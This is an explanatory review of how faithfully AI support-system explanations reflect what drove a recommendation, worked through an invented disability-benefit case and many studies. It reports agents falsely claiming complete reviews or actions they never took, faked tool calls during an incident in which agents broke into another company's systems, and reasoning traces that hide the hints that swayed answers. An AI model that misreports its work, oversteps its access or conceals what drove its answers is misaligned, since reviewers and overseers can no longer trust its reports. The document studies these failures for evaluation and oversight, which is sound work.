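# How far explanations from AI support systems reflect their actual basis and help human reviewers

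## What can an AI support system show the person who reviews its recommendation?

An AI support system is software that recommends a decision to a reviewer, the person who accepts, changes or rejects the recommendation. A lender may use one to suggest whether to grant a loan, a hospital to suggest a diagnosis, and a public agency to suggest whether an applicant qualifies for a benefit. Some systems are scoring models, which turn a fixed list of inputs, such as income or blood pressure, into a number. Others use a language model, which reads documents, calls other software and writes its advice in prose. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) describes a current example from UK immigration, where software from the company Aethis evaluates whether an applicant is eligible and solicitors still make the decisions.

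An AI support system may show the reviewer its recommendation along with a list of the documents it retrieved, citations, a number for each input or a paragraph of reasons. People call all of these explanations, but they are produced in different ways and differ in how closely they reflect the actual basis of the recommendation, meaning the inputs and computation that caused it.

### An invented case, and what its reviewer needs

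In an invented case, a woman applies for a disability benefit, and the agency's support system advises the caseworker to refuse. A scoring model has given the application an approval score of 0.38, below the threshold of 0.50. A language model has written a memo with two grounds for refusal: the file lacks proof of residence, and the applicant's income is above the limit. The memo cites the residence rule, a letter from her employer and a psychiatric report. The agency's access control (the rules that decide which person or program may read which record) lets the caseworker open the rule and the letter but not the psychiatric report. Neither ground has any obvious connection with psychiatry, so he cannot tell why the memo cites the report.

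To decide this application correctly, the caseworker mostly needs to know where to find the relevant evidence. If the rule requires proof of residence and the file contains none, the missing proof is a valid ground for the decision, regardless of what produced the score of 0.38.

The reviewer must also justify the decision to the applicant, and the actual basis of the recommendation matters much more for this. If he cites residence and income in his letter, but the psychiatric report lowered the score, the applicant will contest the wrong grounds by sending in a tenancy agreement and payslips.

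Somebody auditing the system months later may need information about how it was run and used, almost none of which would help the caseworker on the day. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an imagined bank whose chat assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage, although human loan officers keep formal authority over lending. The bank's investigators need to know which version of the model was running, which prompt templates and settings were active, and who approved the rollout. In a parallel scenario about an assistant that drafts clinical notes, investigators also need to know how often clinicians accepted its drafts with minimal edits. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) proposes provenance records that would also let an auditor find out which person approved or altered a result.

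### Where each kind of explanation comes from

| What the reviewer sees | What produces it | When | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | The software around the model | While the system runs | An entry for each document that a search returned |
| Citation | Often the language model, as part of its text; in some products, other software | With the answer or just after it | The rule, the letter and the psychiatric report |
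| Feature attribution | A calculation on the scoring model | Usually after the score | A number for income, another for length of residence |
| Rationale | The language model | Before or after the recommendation | The two grounds in the memo |
| Reasoning trace | The language model | Before the answer | The working text that preceded the memo |
| Reasoning summary | A model that condenses the trace | During or after the trace | A short paragraph in place of that text |
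| Confidence figure | The scoring model, or the language model in its own text | With the recommendation | 0.38, if the agency presents it that way |

A log is a record that the surrounding software makes of what it retrieved, which tools the model called and which model version ran. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a shared format from an open-source project, illustrates what a log can hold. It includes fields for the model that the application requested, the model that produced the response, tool calls, the search query and the retrieved documents, each with a relevance score. But the query, the document list, the text of messages and the results of tool calls are all opt-in, and most of these fields carry a warning about sensitive data. A developer who keeps the defaults gets a record that a search ran, but no list of what it found. (The format is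 still in development, and OpenTelemetry has since moved the retrieval fields to a separate repository.) The relevance score is also easy to misread, because it rates the match between a document and the query, and the search system sets it before the language model processes the document.

A log that records only a model's public name may not be enough for an auditor to identify what ran. In March 2026, Simpson and colleagues ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ten times on each of seven eligibility scenarios that it had failed, and it got none of the 70 runs right. In April, a model with the same name and version number passed most of those scenarios. Aethis has an interest in this finding because it offers a rule engine as the alternative, but a jump from 0 out of 70 is hard to attribute to chance.

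Logs are also hard to read. A caseworker will learn little from document identifiers and token counts. In *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance*, Kalo, Guha and colleagues (2025) distinguish explanations of how a system arrived at a result from explanations of which inputs influenced it. They favour building on records of the process, but concede that these records are often too detailed and give the user too little context.

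A feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it contributed to a model's score. The model does not write these numbers; they are calculated separately. LIME, a common method, alters the input many times, records how the score changes and fits a simple formula to those changes. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which a text classifier predicted "no abnormality" and LIME put the most weight on the word "no". A related method, the counterfactual explanation, describes a minimal change to the input that would have altered the result. For the benefits applicant, that might be a lower income figure that raises the score from 0.38 to 0.50.

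The basis of an explanation is less clear once a language model puts such numbers into words. *Beyond Ranking Accuracy* (2026) distinguishes two arrangements. In one, the language model describes attribution scores that another method has computed. In the other, it picks reasons from a summary of the data without access to the scoring model's parameters or attribution values. The language model that wrote the caseworker's memo may have received a list of attributions with residence and income at the top, or it may have received only the file and the advice to refuse, and found two grounds that would support a refusal. The memo might read exactly the same in both cases.

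A rationale is text in which the model gives reasons for its recommendation. If the model writes these reasons after its recommendation, they cannot have contributed to it, but the request for them might have. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) tested whether asking for an explanation changes the choices models make under risk. Asking for one sentence moved most models closer to the choices of an economically rational agent, while asking for a full mathematical explanation often left them less rational than the shorter request did. So a developer who adds a "reasons" box to a support system may also change its recommendations.

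A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its answer. Asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, a model will typically write out Pythagoras's theorem, calculate 13 cm for the third side and add the sides to get 30 cm. The trace can affect the answer because the model reads its own earlier text as it continues. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues accept that the trace often improves performance and helps people follow and debug an answer, but they dispute the inference that it therefore reveals how the model reached that answer. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought made this inference, including 16 of the 42 medical papers.

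Some developers withhold the trace and instead show a shorter version, called a reasoning summary. The summary has the same flaws as the trace and can also omit information the trace contained.

Confidence figures look the most exact of these, and reviewers need to check most carefully where they come from. The 0.38 is calculated, but it means "a 38% chance that this applicant qualifies" only if somebody has checked that about 38% of past applicants with scores near 0.38 did qualify. If the memo had instead included the sentence "I am 90% confident that refusal is correct", the 90% would be part of the language model's text, with the same standing as the rest of the rationale.

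### A log against the model's own account

The most useful distinction is between what the surrounding software records and what the model writes about itself. Researchers can compare the two. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve language models five file-review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service and checking a set of mathematical proofs. The models worked as agents, opening files and running searches on their own over many steps. The researchers then compared each agent's final report with the record of its tool calls.

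In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread, even though a single line unique to a file was enough to count it as read. Of these incomplete runs, 52.8% ended with an explicit claim of a complete review, and another 27.5% ended with a report that didn't mention the gap. The combined share ranged from 59% to 96% across models. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to make thorough reading laborious, and they warn against applying the rates to other tasks. A dozen-page disability file, for example, is much easier to read than a code repository. Still, the test could identify false or incomplete reports by comparing them with the record of the run, without guessing what happened inside the model. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) also found agents that claimed to have sent a message, uploaded a file or completed a booking when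 the record showed no such action.

The log is better evidence, then, but only of which documents reached the model, not of whether they affected its recommendation. In the same experiment, the researchers had planted defects in the files. When all the lines that revealed a defect had reached the model, the agent reported the defect 83.2% of the time. When they had not, it did so 1.8% of the time. A missing log entry is therefore strong evidence against a ground that depends on the document. If the agency's log has no entry for the employer's letter, the caseworker should distrust what the memo draws from it. If the log does list the psychiatric report, he has learned only that the system retrieved it. The log's level of detail also matters. Of the runs that accessed every file, 17.8% had read less than half of the lines, which a log of file names would not have shown.

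To find out whether a document influenced an answer, someone has to remove it and run the system again. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) did this for a question about whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood shared a nationality. The model answered correctly and cited the two right documents out of the ten it had retrieved. When the researchers removed each document in turn, their measure rated one of the two cited documents as weak and seven uncited ones as influential. This illustrates that the documents a system retrieves, those it cites and those that influence its answer can differ, but a single example with a small model proves little, and the measure is crude. It counts changed words and changed citations on a scale from 0 to 1, and its average over the example was 0.97. Removing almost any document therefore changed almost the whole answer, and even the "weak"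 citation must have scored above 0.6.

A log is also independent only if the model cannot write to it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. Ojewale and colleagues ask that audit trail entries be read-only or tamper-evident so that they can serve as reliable evidence.

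### Faithful, plausible and correct

An explanation is faithful if it reflects the actual basis of the recommendation, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. It can be both even when the recommendation is wrong. Researchers test faithfulness by experiment because nobody can judge it from the text alone. Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard, which also requires the stated steps to be sound reasoning. The first definition is more useful to a reviewer because it allows an explanation of a bad decision to count as faithful.

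A correct answer can come with a false explanation. In one documented pattern, a model writes that the third side of a triangle is 16 cm, but then adds 13 cm to the other two sides and gets the correct perimeter. Using 16 cm would have given 33 cm. The same could happen in the benefits case. Suppose the applicant's income is above the limit, so refusal is correct, but the score fell because of the psychiatric report. No check the caseworker can make would reveal a problem with the income ground given in the memo. The next applicant with a similar report and a lower income would get the same low score.

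A wrong answer can come with an equally tidy explanation. Barez and colleagues imagine a prompt that contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". The model may copy 32 into its last step and never mention where the figure came from. This is dangerous because the text gives the reviewer no reason to look further. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that reasoning traces may raise users' trust because they appear plausible. Asking the model to explain itself does not solve the problem, according to *Explainability of Large Language Models*, which holds that language models have no capacity to represent themselves. A weaker claim is enough here, that nothing in the way a model writes a rationale forces the text to match the computation.

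Faithful explanations can also be unconvincing. A doctor may think the word "no" is too crude to be the reason for a classifier's result, even when it is the reason. A faithful explanation of a wrong recommendation is about the most useful thing a support system could show. If the memo had read "income above the limit, taking the employer's figure of 14,000 as monthly pay", the caseworker could have opened the letter, seen that the figure was annual, and rejected that reason.

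## What makes an explanation faithful, and how can that be tested?

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers kept confusing faithful explanations with plausible ones, and that this was dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the judge wrongly believes that the explanation shows how the model reached its prediction, a convincing explanation may be worse than a clumsy one, which would at least raise doubts.

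Jacovi and Goldberg also objected to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation short enough to read leaves out part of the computation, so there will always be some input on which it doesn't match the model's behavior. Finding such an input therefore reveals little about whether the explanations are good enough to use. They preferred to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular group of similar inputs. At the benefits agency, for instance, the memos might reflect the actual basis closely in files that contain only payslips and badly in files with medical reports, and a single rating for all the memos would hide the difference. They left the design of such a graded measure to others.

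Even experienced caseworkers cannot measure a memo's faithfulness by rating it, because they don't know how the system reached its recommendation. If they knew that, they would not need the memo. They can judge only whether the memo gives the reasons a sensible official would give. Comparing the memo with a model answer written by experts has the same flaw, especially when the recommendation is wrong, because a memo can score well by giving the reasons the system should have used, even if it used others.

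A test of faithfulness has to compare the explanation with the model's behaviour. Checking whether reviewers decide better with the explanation than without it does not test faithfulness, because an unfaithful explanation can also improve their decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, although none of the highlights showed what the answers were based on.

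### Removing what the explanation cites

Faizan and Alharthi removed whole documents, but the same test works on any part of the input that an explanation cites. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) expresses this test as two formulas. Let m(x) be the probability the model assigns to its own answer when it receives the whole input x, and let r be the part the explanation cites.

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

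sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A high comprehensiveness score means the model became less confident in its answer when the cited part was removed, as expected if that part mattered. A negative score means it became more confident. For sufficiency, by contrast, a score near zero is good, because it means the cited part alone supports the answer about as well as the whole input does.

In the invented benefits case, the approval score of 0.38 means a refusal score of 0.62. Suppose the agency deletes the employer's letter, on which the income ground rests, and the refusal score falls only to 0.60, giving a comprehensiveness of 0.02. With the letter alone, the refusal score is 0.35, so sufficiency is 0.27. Both figures are evidence against the income ground as a faithful explanation. If deleting the psychiatric report instead lowers the refusal score to 0.30, the report's comprehensiveness is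 0.32, and the agency has good reason to think that the report strongly influenced the score.

Because deleting almost anything may disturb a model, DeYoung and colleagues also deleted words at random. For a classifier of film reviews, deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by 0.187 on average, against 0.058 for random words. The same experiment supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about human judgement. Attention weights, which are numbers inside the model that set how much it draws on each word, matched the words that people had marked as evidence better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280 on a measure of agreement). Yet deleting the words with the highest attention weights lowered confidence by only 0.129, less than deleting the words that LIME ranked highest.

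Removal tests have limits. The memo's other ground is that the file lacks proof of residence, and a missing document can't be deleted. To test that ground, the agency would have to insert a tenancy agreement and see whether the recommendation changes. Deletion can also produce a file unlike any the model has processed before, so that a change in the score partly reflects how unusual the file is. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that removal tests also assume that each part of the input contributes independently of the others, which is often untrue under benefit rules.

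### Two grounds, each enough to refuse

Suppose the agency's system refuses anyone who lacks proof of residence or whose income is above the limit, and the applicant fails on both counts. If the agency adds a tenancy agreement to the file, the system still refuses because of the income. If the agency instead lowers the income below the limit, the system still refuses because proof of residence is missing. The system approves the application only when both are changed at once. Testing one ground at a time therefore makes both appear irrelevant, though each was enough for refusal.

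The sufficiency score partly solves this problem. If the income ground has a comprehensiveness of zero but also a sufficiency score near zero, it could have produced the decision alone, and something else in the file must also be enough to support it. An irrelevant ground would also have low comprehensiveness, but its sufficiency score would be poor. Finding the other support requires testing combinations of documents, and ten documents have 1,024 combinations. Shapley values, a common kind of feature attribution, average over such combinations.

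Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, worked out how often this situation can arise. He turned seven sets of rules into small programs, including US rules for food assistance, public housing and student aid, and checked every combination of facts. Of the 3,108 combinations that led to a denial of food assistance, 2,176 had at least two independent reasons. These are counts of possible cases, not of real applicants. In one public housing example, a family has assets above the limit and owns a suitable home, and either fact bars admission. A language model correctly explained that the assets were too high, but a family that reduced its assets and applied again would still be refused because of the home.

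The rules alone determine whether an explanation shows the applicant how to reverse a denial. Each reason is a set of just enough facts to guarantee a denial, leaving aside what the person is asking for. Changing the cited facts can reverse the decision only if the explanation cites at least one fact from every such set. Here the sets are {assets} and {home}, so an explanation that cites only the assets misses the second set. If all the reasons shared a fact, citing that fact would be enough. In six of the seven rule systems, no single correct reason would be enough for at least 95% of the denials with several reasons.

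Arunkumar then had 20 language models explain such denials. For 37% of the 17,859 explanations that stated one true reason in full, a person who acted on the explanation would still have been denied. The standard prompt probably made this worse by asking for two to four sentences, and asking for every applicable rule helped all the open models that had room to improve. A language model asked to judge whether the stated reasons were correct passed nearly all the explanations, but a strong model asked whether acting on the explanation would work found the failures. An explanation can therefore be faithful in what it states and still mislead the applicant who relies on it, so checking only that the reason is true is not enough for a caseworker writing a refusal letter.

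### Planting a hint

Removal tests work best when the explanation points to a specific part of the input. For free-text explanations, researchers more often use the hint test, in which they add a cue and, if the model follows it, check whether the explanation includes that fact. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) used three kinds of cue: a statement that a Stanford professor thinks a certain answer is right, a label in the question's metadata, and black squares that mark the suggested option.

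Suppose a researcher asks a model 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asks them again with a hint that points to an option the model did not choose the first time. The model switches to the hinted option on 200 questions, and 50 of those 200 traces mention the hint. The measured rate of mentioning the hint is 50/200, or 25%. The calculation excludes the other 800 questions.

Some of the 200 answers might have switched without the hint, because models can give different answers to the same question. The researcher can estimate how many by asking the question twice without the hint and counting the answers that switch to the option the hint would have suggested. Suppose the estimate is 40. The hint then influenced about 160 answers, and the corrected rate depends on how many of the 40 chance switches have traces that mention the hint. If none do, the rate rises to 50/160, or 31%. If they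 mention it as often as the rest, they account for 10 of the 50 mentions and the rate stays at 40/160, or 25%. If all 40 mention it, only 10 mentions remain for the 160 influenced answers, and the rate drops to 6%. This last case is unlikely, but a model can comment on a professor's opinion in its trace without following it, so the researcher cannot assume that the correction always raises the rate.

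Even when corrected, the test misses some influences. It doesn't count a hint that raises the probability of an answer from 20% to 45% if the model still chooses a different one. It also covers only influences that someone thought to plant, which matters more for a benefits agency. A model that reliably reports when a professor's opinion influenced its answer may still not mention that a psychiatric report did.

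Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, add that tests that rely on such cues will stop working as models improve, because better models will no longer follow them. They quote Anthropic's admission, in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had no viable dedicated evaluation of reasoning faithfulness. But the cues still worked in early 2026. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 questions with five types of hint, for at most 29,880 hinted runs. The models switched to the hinted wrong answer in 10,276 of them, about a third.

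### Who decides whether a trace mentions the hint?

Researchers use software to count mentions like the 50 in the worked example, because thousands of traces are too many to read by hand. Young applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 traces and found that the choice of classifier changed the result considerably. A list of 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", gave a rate of 74.4%. The same list followed by a panel of three language models gave 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, asked to judge whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%.

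The gap was widest for hints that appeal to someone's opinion, where the rate was 97.3% under the pattern list with its panel and 53.9% under Sonnet. In 883 of those 2,034 cases, the panel method accepted the trace and Sonnet rejected it, while the reverse happened twice. In a typical disputed trace, the model notes that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry and says that it also arrives at B. This passes if the trace only has to mention the hint, but fails if it has to state that the answer depended on the professor. The model rankings also changed, with Qwen3.5-27B falling from first of 12 under the panel method to seventh under Sonnet, and OLMo-3.1-32B rising from ninth to third.

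Young considers both readings defensible, and he had no human labels to decide between them. The stricter reading seems closer to what a reviewer needs. The model had answered differently before it saw the professor's opinion, so a trace that presents B as the result of independent analysis is probably false, even though it names the professor. For metadata hints, however, Sonnet accepted more traces than the panel method did, sometimes because of a vague phrase like "expected format". *Lie to Me* (2026), the companion study that produced the traces, reports rates from 35.5% to 79.4% across hint types with Sonnet as the only judge, so a single percentage for a model depends on the mix of hints as well as on the judge. Hint-test figures from different studies are hardly comparable unless the studies used the same classifier.

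### Cutting and corrupting the trace

Another kind of test changes the reasoning trace but not the question. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried four such changes on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) uses the same four to compare languages with more and less training material.

Two of the changes test whether the model uses its trace at all. In one, the researchers cut the trace off after each sentence and asked for an answer at that point. If the answer is already fixed before the reasoning starts, the reasoning did not produce it. In the other, they inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. The researchers changed the 24% to 20% partway through the trace.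 The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, so it had evidently followed the altered trace.

The remaining changes test whether the trace improves answers for reasons other than its readable meaning. A longer text gives the model more computation before it answers, and that alone might improve its answers. Lanham and colleagues therefore replaced the trace with rows of dots, and found no gain in accuracy. The wording might also carry information that people cannot read, so they had another model paraphrase the trace without seeing the question. Accuracy stayed about the same.

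The trace's effect varied greatly by task. It changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. On the easiest set, the model got 96% right with or without a trace. A larger model also tended to depend on its trace less than a mid-sized one. The percentages are dated because they come from 2023 models, which developers had not trained to reason at length. The pattern still suggests that a trace is least informative on cases that are easy for the model.

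An agency could run a version of this test. If the trace behind the memo contains the line "income 14,000 a month, above the limit", the agency could change "a month" to "a year" and see whether the system still advises refusal. If it does, the line probably did not lead to the advice, or another ground was enough on its own.

But Lanham and colleagues had no independent access to the model's real reasoning, and they say that passing these tests does not prove a trace faithful. Failing them does not quite prove it unfaithful either, because a model that can reach the answer without the trace may still describe correctly why the answer is right. A trace that passes but misleads is more troubling for a reviewer. Suppose the psychiatric report inclines the model towards refusal, the model writes an argument about income, and the argument then leads it to refuse. Cutting the trace would change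 the recommendation, so the trace would pass, even though it does not mention the report.

### Can a trace be faithful without naming the hint?

Zaman and Srivastava defend traces of roughly this kind. They argue that the hint test mistakenly counts incomplete traces as unfaithful. A model's computation is spread over a great many numbers, so a short line of prose has to leave something out. When they ran the hint test on three small models, it classed at least 80% of the traces as unfaithful in every setting. They then applied other tests to those traces.

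Replacing the trace with three dots changed the answer for more than 20% of the traces judged unfaithful in many settings, and for 60% with one model and the black-square hint. A second method makes the model unlearn a single step of the trace. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces that could be tested this way contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer. One such step was enough for the whole trace to count as faithful, which is a generous standard.

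Next they sampled many traces for each question. If a model sometimes mentions the hint and sometimes doesn't, they reasoned, the omission is more likely a matter of compression. Their measure, faithful@k, is the chance that at least one of k traces mentions the hint. With n traces that followed the hint, c of which mention it,

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces from n. If 5 of 20 traces mention the hint, the figure is 25% for one trace and 72% for four. With the professor hint, one model came close to 90% at 16 traces, and the two others stayed below 50%. With the metadata and black-square hints, extra traces made little difference in these small models.

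Their most interesting evidence separates two ways a hint can affect an answer. Let p(question, trace) be the probability of the hinted answer, given a version of the question and a version of the trace.

direct effect = p(hinted question, original trace) − p(plain question, original trace)

indirect effect = p(plain question, hinted trace) − p(plain question, original trace)

If the probability is 0.10 with neither change, 0.30 with only the question changed, and 0.35 with only the trace changed, the direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.25. The indirect effect shows that a trace written with the hint present makes the model more likely to give the hinted answer even after the hint is removed. Zaman and Srivastava found a reliable indirect effect for the professor hint in all three small models and on all three sets of questions, in traces that did not mention the hint. They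 conclude that such traces are not merely stories made up after the answer was settled.

That conclusion seems right, but its value to a reviewer is limited. It shows that the trace helped to cause the answer, not that a reader could learn from the trace what prompted it. A caseworker also sees one memo, not the best of 16. The sampling result also depends on a language model that judged whether each trace mentioned the hint. Its precision was 36% and its recall 31%, so about two thirds of the mentions it reported were false and it missed about two thirds of the real ones. False mentions accumulate over repeated sampling. If a judge wrongly reported a mention in 5% of traces, it would report at least one in 56% of sets of 16. The flat results for the other hints suggest that false mentions don't fully explain the result. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the dots and unlearning tests on traces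 that contained none of the hint's wording, and the findings held, but that check did not cover the sampling.

The best reply is to accept their distinction but deny that it excuses the omission. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a model trained on maths problems learned to follow wrong hints more and more often but seldom mentioned them, which the paper calls a "completeness failure". Four changes to the training method made the model mention the hints much more often, so the omissions were not an unavoidable result of putting computation into words. An explanation that leaves out the deciding factor fails at its main purpose for a reviewer, whatever researchers call the failure.

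### Predicting the answer to a changed case

The last kind of test checks whether people can use an explanation to predict the model's answers to other questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that says eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would infer that the model will also say penguins can fly, so the researchers ask it about penguins and compare its answer with that inference. Their precision score is the share of such inferences that match the model's answers, excluding cases where the explanation supports no inference. People make the inferences, but their opinions of the explanation don't count towards the score.

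GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached a precision of about 80% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give 50%. Reasoning written before the answer did not do substantially better than reasons written afterwards. Precision did not correlate with how factually correct and coherent people found the explanations, further evidence that a reviewer's approval is a poor guide to faithfulness.

A weakness of this design, as *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) notes, is that readers may predict the model from their general knowledge and ignore the explanation. Later studies therefore collect two predictions, one without the explanation and one with it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses this procedure, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses it with both people and language models as predictors. Mayne and colleagues express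 the improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, from data on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's explanation of its own answer also helped more than an explanation by another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This is the best evidence so far that such explanations contain some real information about the model. The gain is modest, however, since even the best explanations corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions. In roughly 5% to 15% of cases, all five predictor models were wrong after reading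 the explanation. For example, GPT-5.2 explained that it would not swerve a car because it avoided taking active measures, then chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes of the pedestrians.

This test handles several sufficient grounds better than removal does. If the memo gives income as the only ground, a reader will predict approval once the income is corrected. If another ground is also sufficient, the system will refuse again, and the failed prediction will show that the memo was incomplete. But an explanation can pass the test by citing something that merely accompanies the real cause. Suppose psychiatric reports cause the refusals, but nearly all applicants with such reports also lack proof of residence. A reader whose memo cites the missing proof will still predict most refusals correctly. Mayne and colleagues chose real cases that differ in at most two features, because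 artificial edits can create patients who make no medical sense. Real cases keep such coincidences, though, and it may take an artificial edit to separate the report from the missing proof.

A prediction test also requires an answer that a reader can state in advance. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) points out that a reader may foresee that a news summary will mention the Olympic opening ceremony, but not how it will be worded. An agency could test whether readers can predict approval or refusal from its memos. For the text of the memos, it could test only coarser predictions, such as whether the next one will mention income.

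## Do written rationales and reasoning traces disclose what drove the recommendation?

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) showed that a model's written reasoning can leave out what swayed its answer. In one experiment, they put several worked examples before the question and ordered the options so that the correct answer in the examples was always (A). In another, they added a suggested answer to the prompt. Cornish and Rogers (2025), who built their own test on this design, describe the explanations from GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 as plausible but unfaithful in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*.

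Those two models wrote out their reasoning only when the prompt asked for it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran the hint test on reasoning models, which developers train to write a trace before they answer. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, which covers school, university and professional subjects, and GPQA, which contains graduate-level science. The six kinds of hint included a user's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, an answer key in the question's metadata, and a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer.

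In Anthropic's study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in an average of 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. For hints about unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Both models mentioned the hint less often on the harder GPQA questions, with a relative drop of 44% for Claude and 32% for R1. The traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a lack of room is unlikely to explain the omissions.

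Both models date from early 2025, and two is a small sample. Young's *Lie to Me* tested 12 open-weight models, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of this variation. Two 32-billion-parameter models scored 56.3% and 81.0%, and GPT-OSS-120B, which uses only about 5 billion parameters at a time, scored 84.9%. A buyer can't infer the rate from the maker either, since DeepSeek's older R1 scored 74.8%, 15 points below its newer model.

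These percentages do not account for how often the hints worked. The models switched to the hinted answer in only about a third of runs, so in roughly one run in ten, a model changed to a wrong answer and its trace did not give the hint as a reason.

### Which influences go unmentioned

In Young's data, models were least likely to acknowledge a hint that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. They acknowledged it in only 35.5% of the affected traces, compared with 77.7% for a hint about the automated grader and 79.4% for a leaked answer key. GPT-OSS-120B had one of the highest acknowledgment rates overall, but it acknowledged its supposed earlier answer only 16.7% of the time.

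Suppose the benefits agency's applicant also applied last year, the system advised refusal, and that memo is in her file. The memo is close to what Young planted. If Young's result carries over, the model may rely on the old recommendation and write a trace that reads like a fresh assessment.

The evidence that disclosure depends on the type of hint is much stronger than the evidence for how the types rank. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) found almost the reverse order on one set of problems, with models acknowledging leaked answers only 1–3% of the time and hints that appealed to someone's opinion 17–47% of the time. Wording is a likely reason for the difference, since Young's leaked-key hint included an explicit instruction to use the information, which may have prompted the model to mention the key.

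*Unspoken Hints* also found that models acknowledged a hint more than 80% of the time when it was a correct equation for a maths problem. A model has to work through an equation in writing to use it, but it can adopt a suggested answer letter without mentioning it.

Whether a trace mentions a hint also depends on whether the hint agrees with the model's own working. Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles about the order of objects, such as five birds on a branch, and added what looked like a developer's note saying the correct answer was (A). The trace mentioned the note in 283 of 299 cases (94.6%) when (A) was wrong, but in 2 of 146 when (A) was right. Unlike most hint tests, this one counted every case, not just those in which the answer changed.

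R1 solved all but one of the puzzles without a hint, so a trace that omits a correct note could still be faithful if R1 didn't need the note. But Cornish and Rogers found that the notes changed how often R1's traces included a second check of its work. About 62% did without a hint, compared with 45% with a correct note and nearly 100% with a wrong one. The correct note apparently made R1 less careful, although the trace almost never mentioned it. Cornish and Rogers concede that the note may have changed only what R1 wrote about checking and not the underlying computation.

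The result is mildly encouraging for rules with a definite answer. If a misleading cue in the file conflicts with an income calculation, the model will probably encounter the conflict and write about it. The result is less encouraging for matters of judgement, such as whether an applicant's account of her symptoms is credible, because there is no calculation to contradict the cue and so the model has less reason to mention it.

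### The trace mentions more than the final answer

A caseworker usually reads the memo, not the trace behind it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared traces with final answers, using the same 12 models and questions. In 10,506 cases where the model had chosen the hinted wrong answer, he searched both for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "metadata".

| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
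|---|---|
| In the trace only | 55.4% |
| In both | 32.4% |
| In neither | 11.8% |
| In the final answer only | 0.5% |

The gap between reasoning traces and final answers varied greatly across models. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 final answers contained such a word, although 93% of its traces did. Qwen3.5-27B used such words in its trace but left them out of its answer in only about a fifth of its cases.

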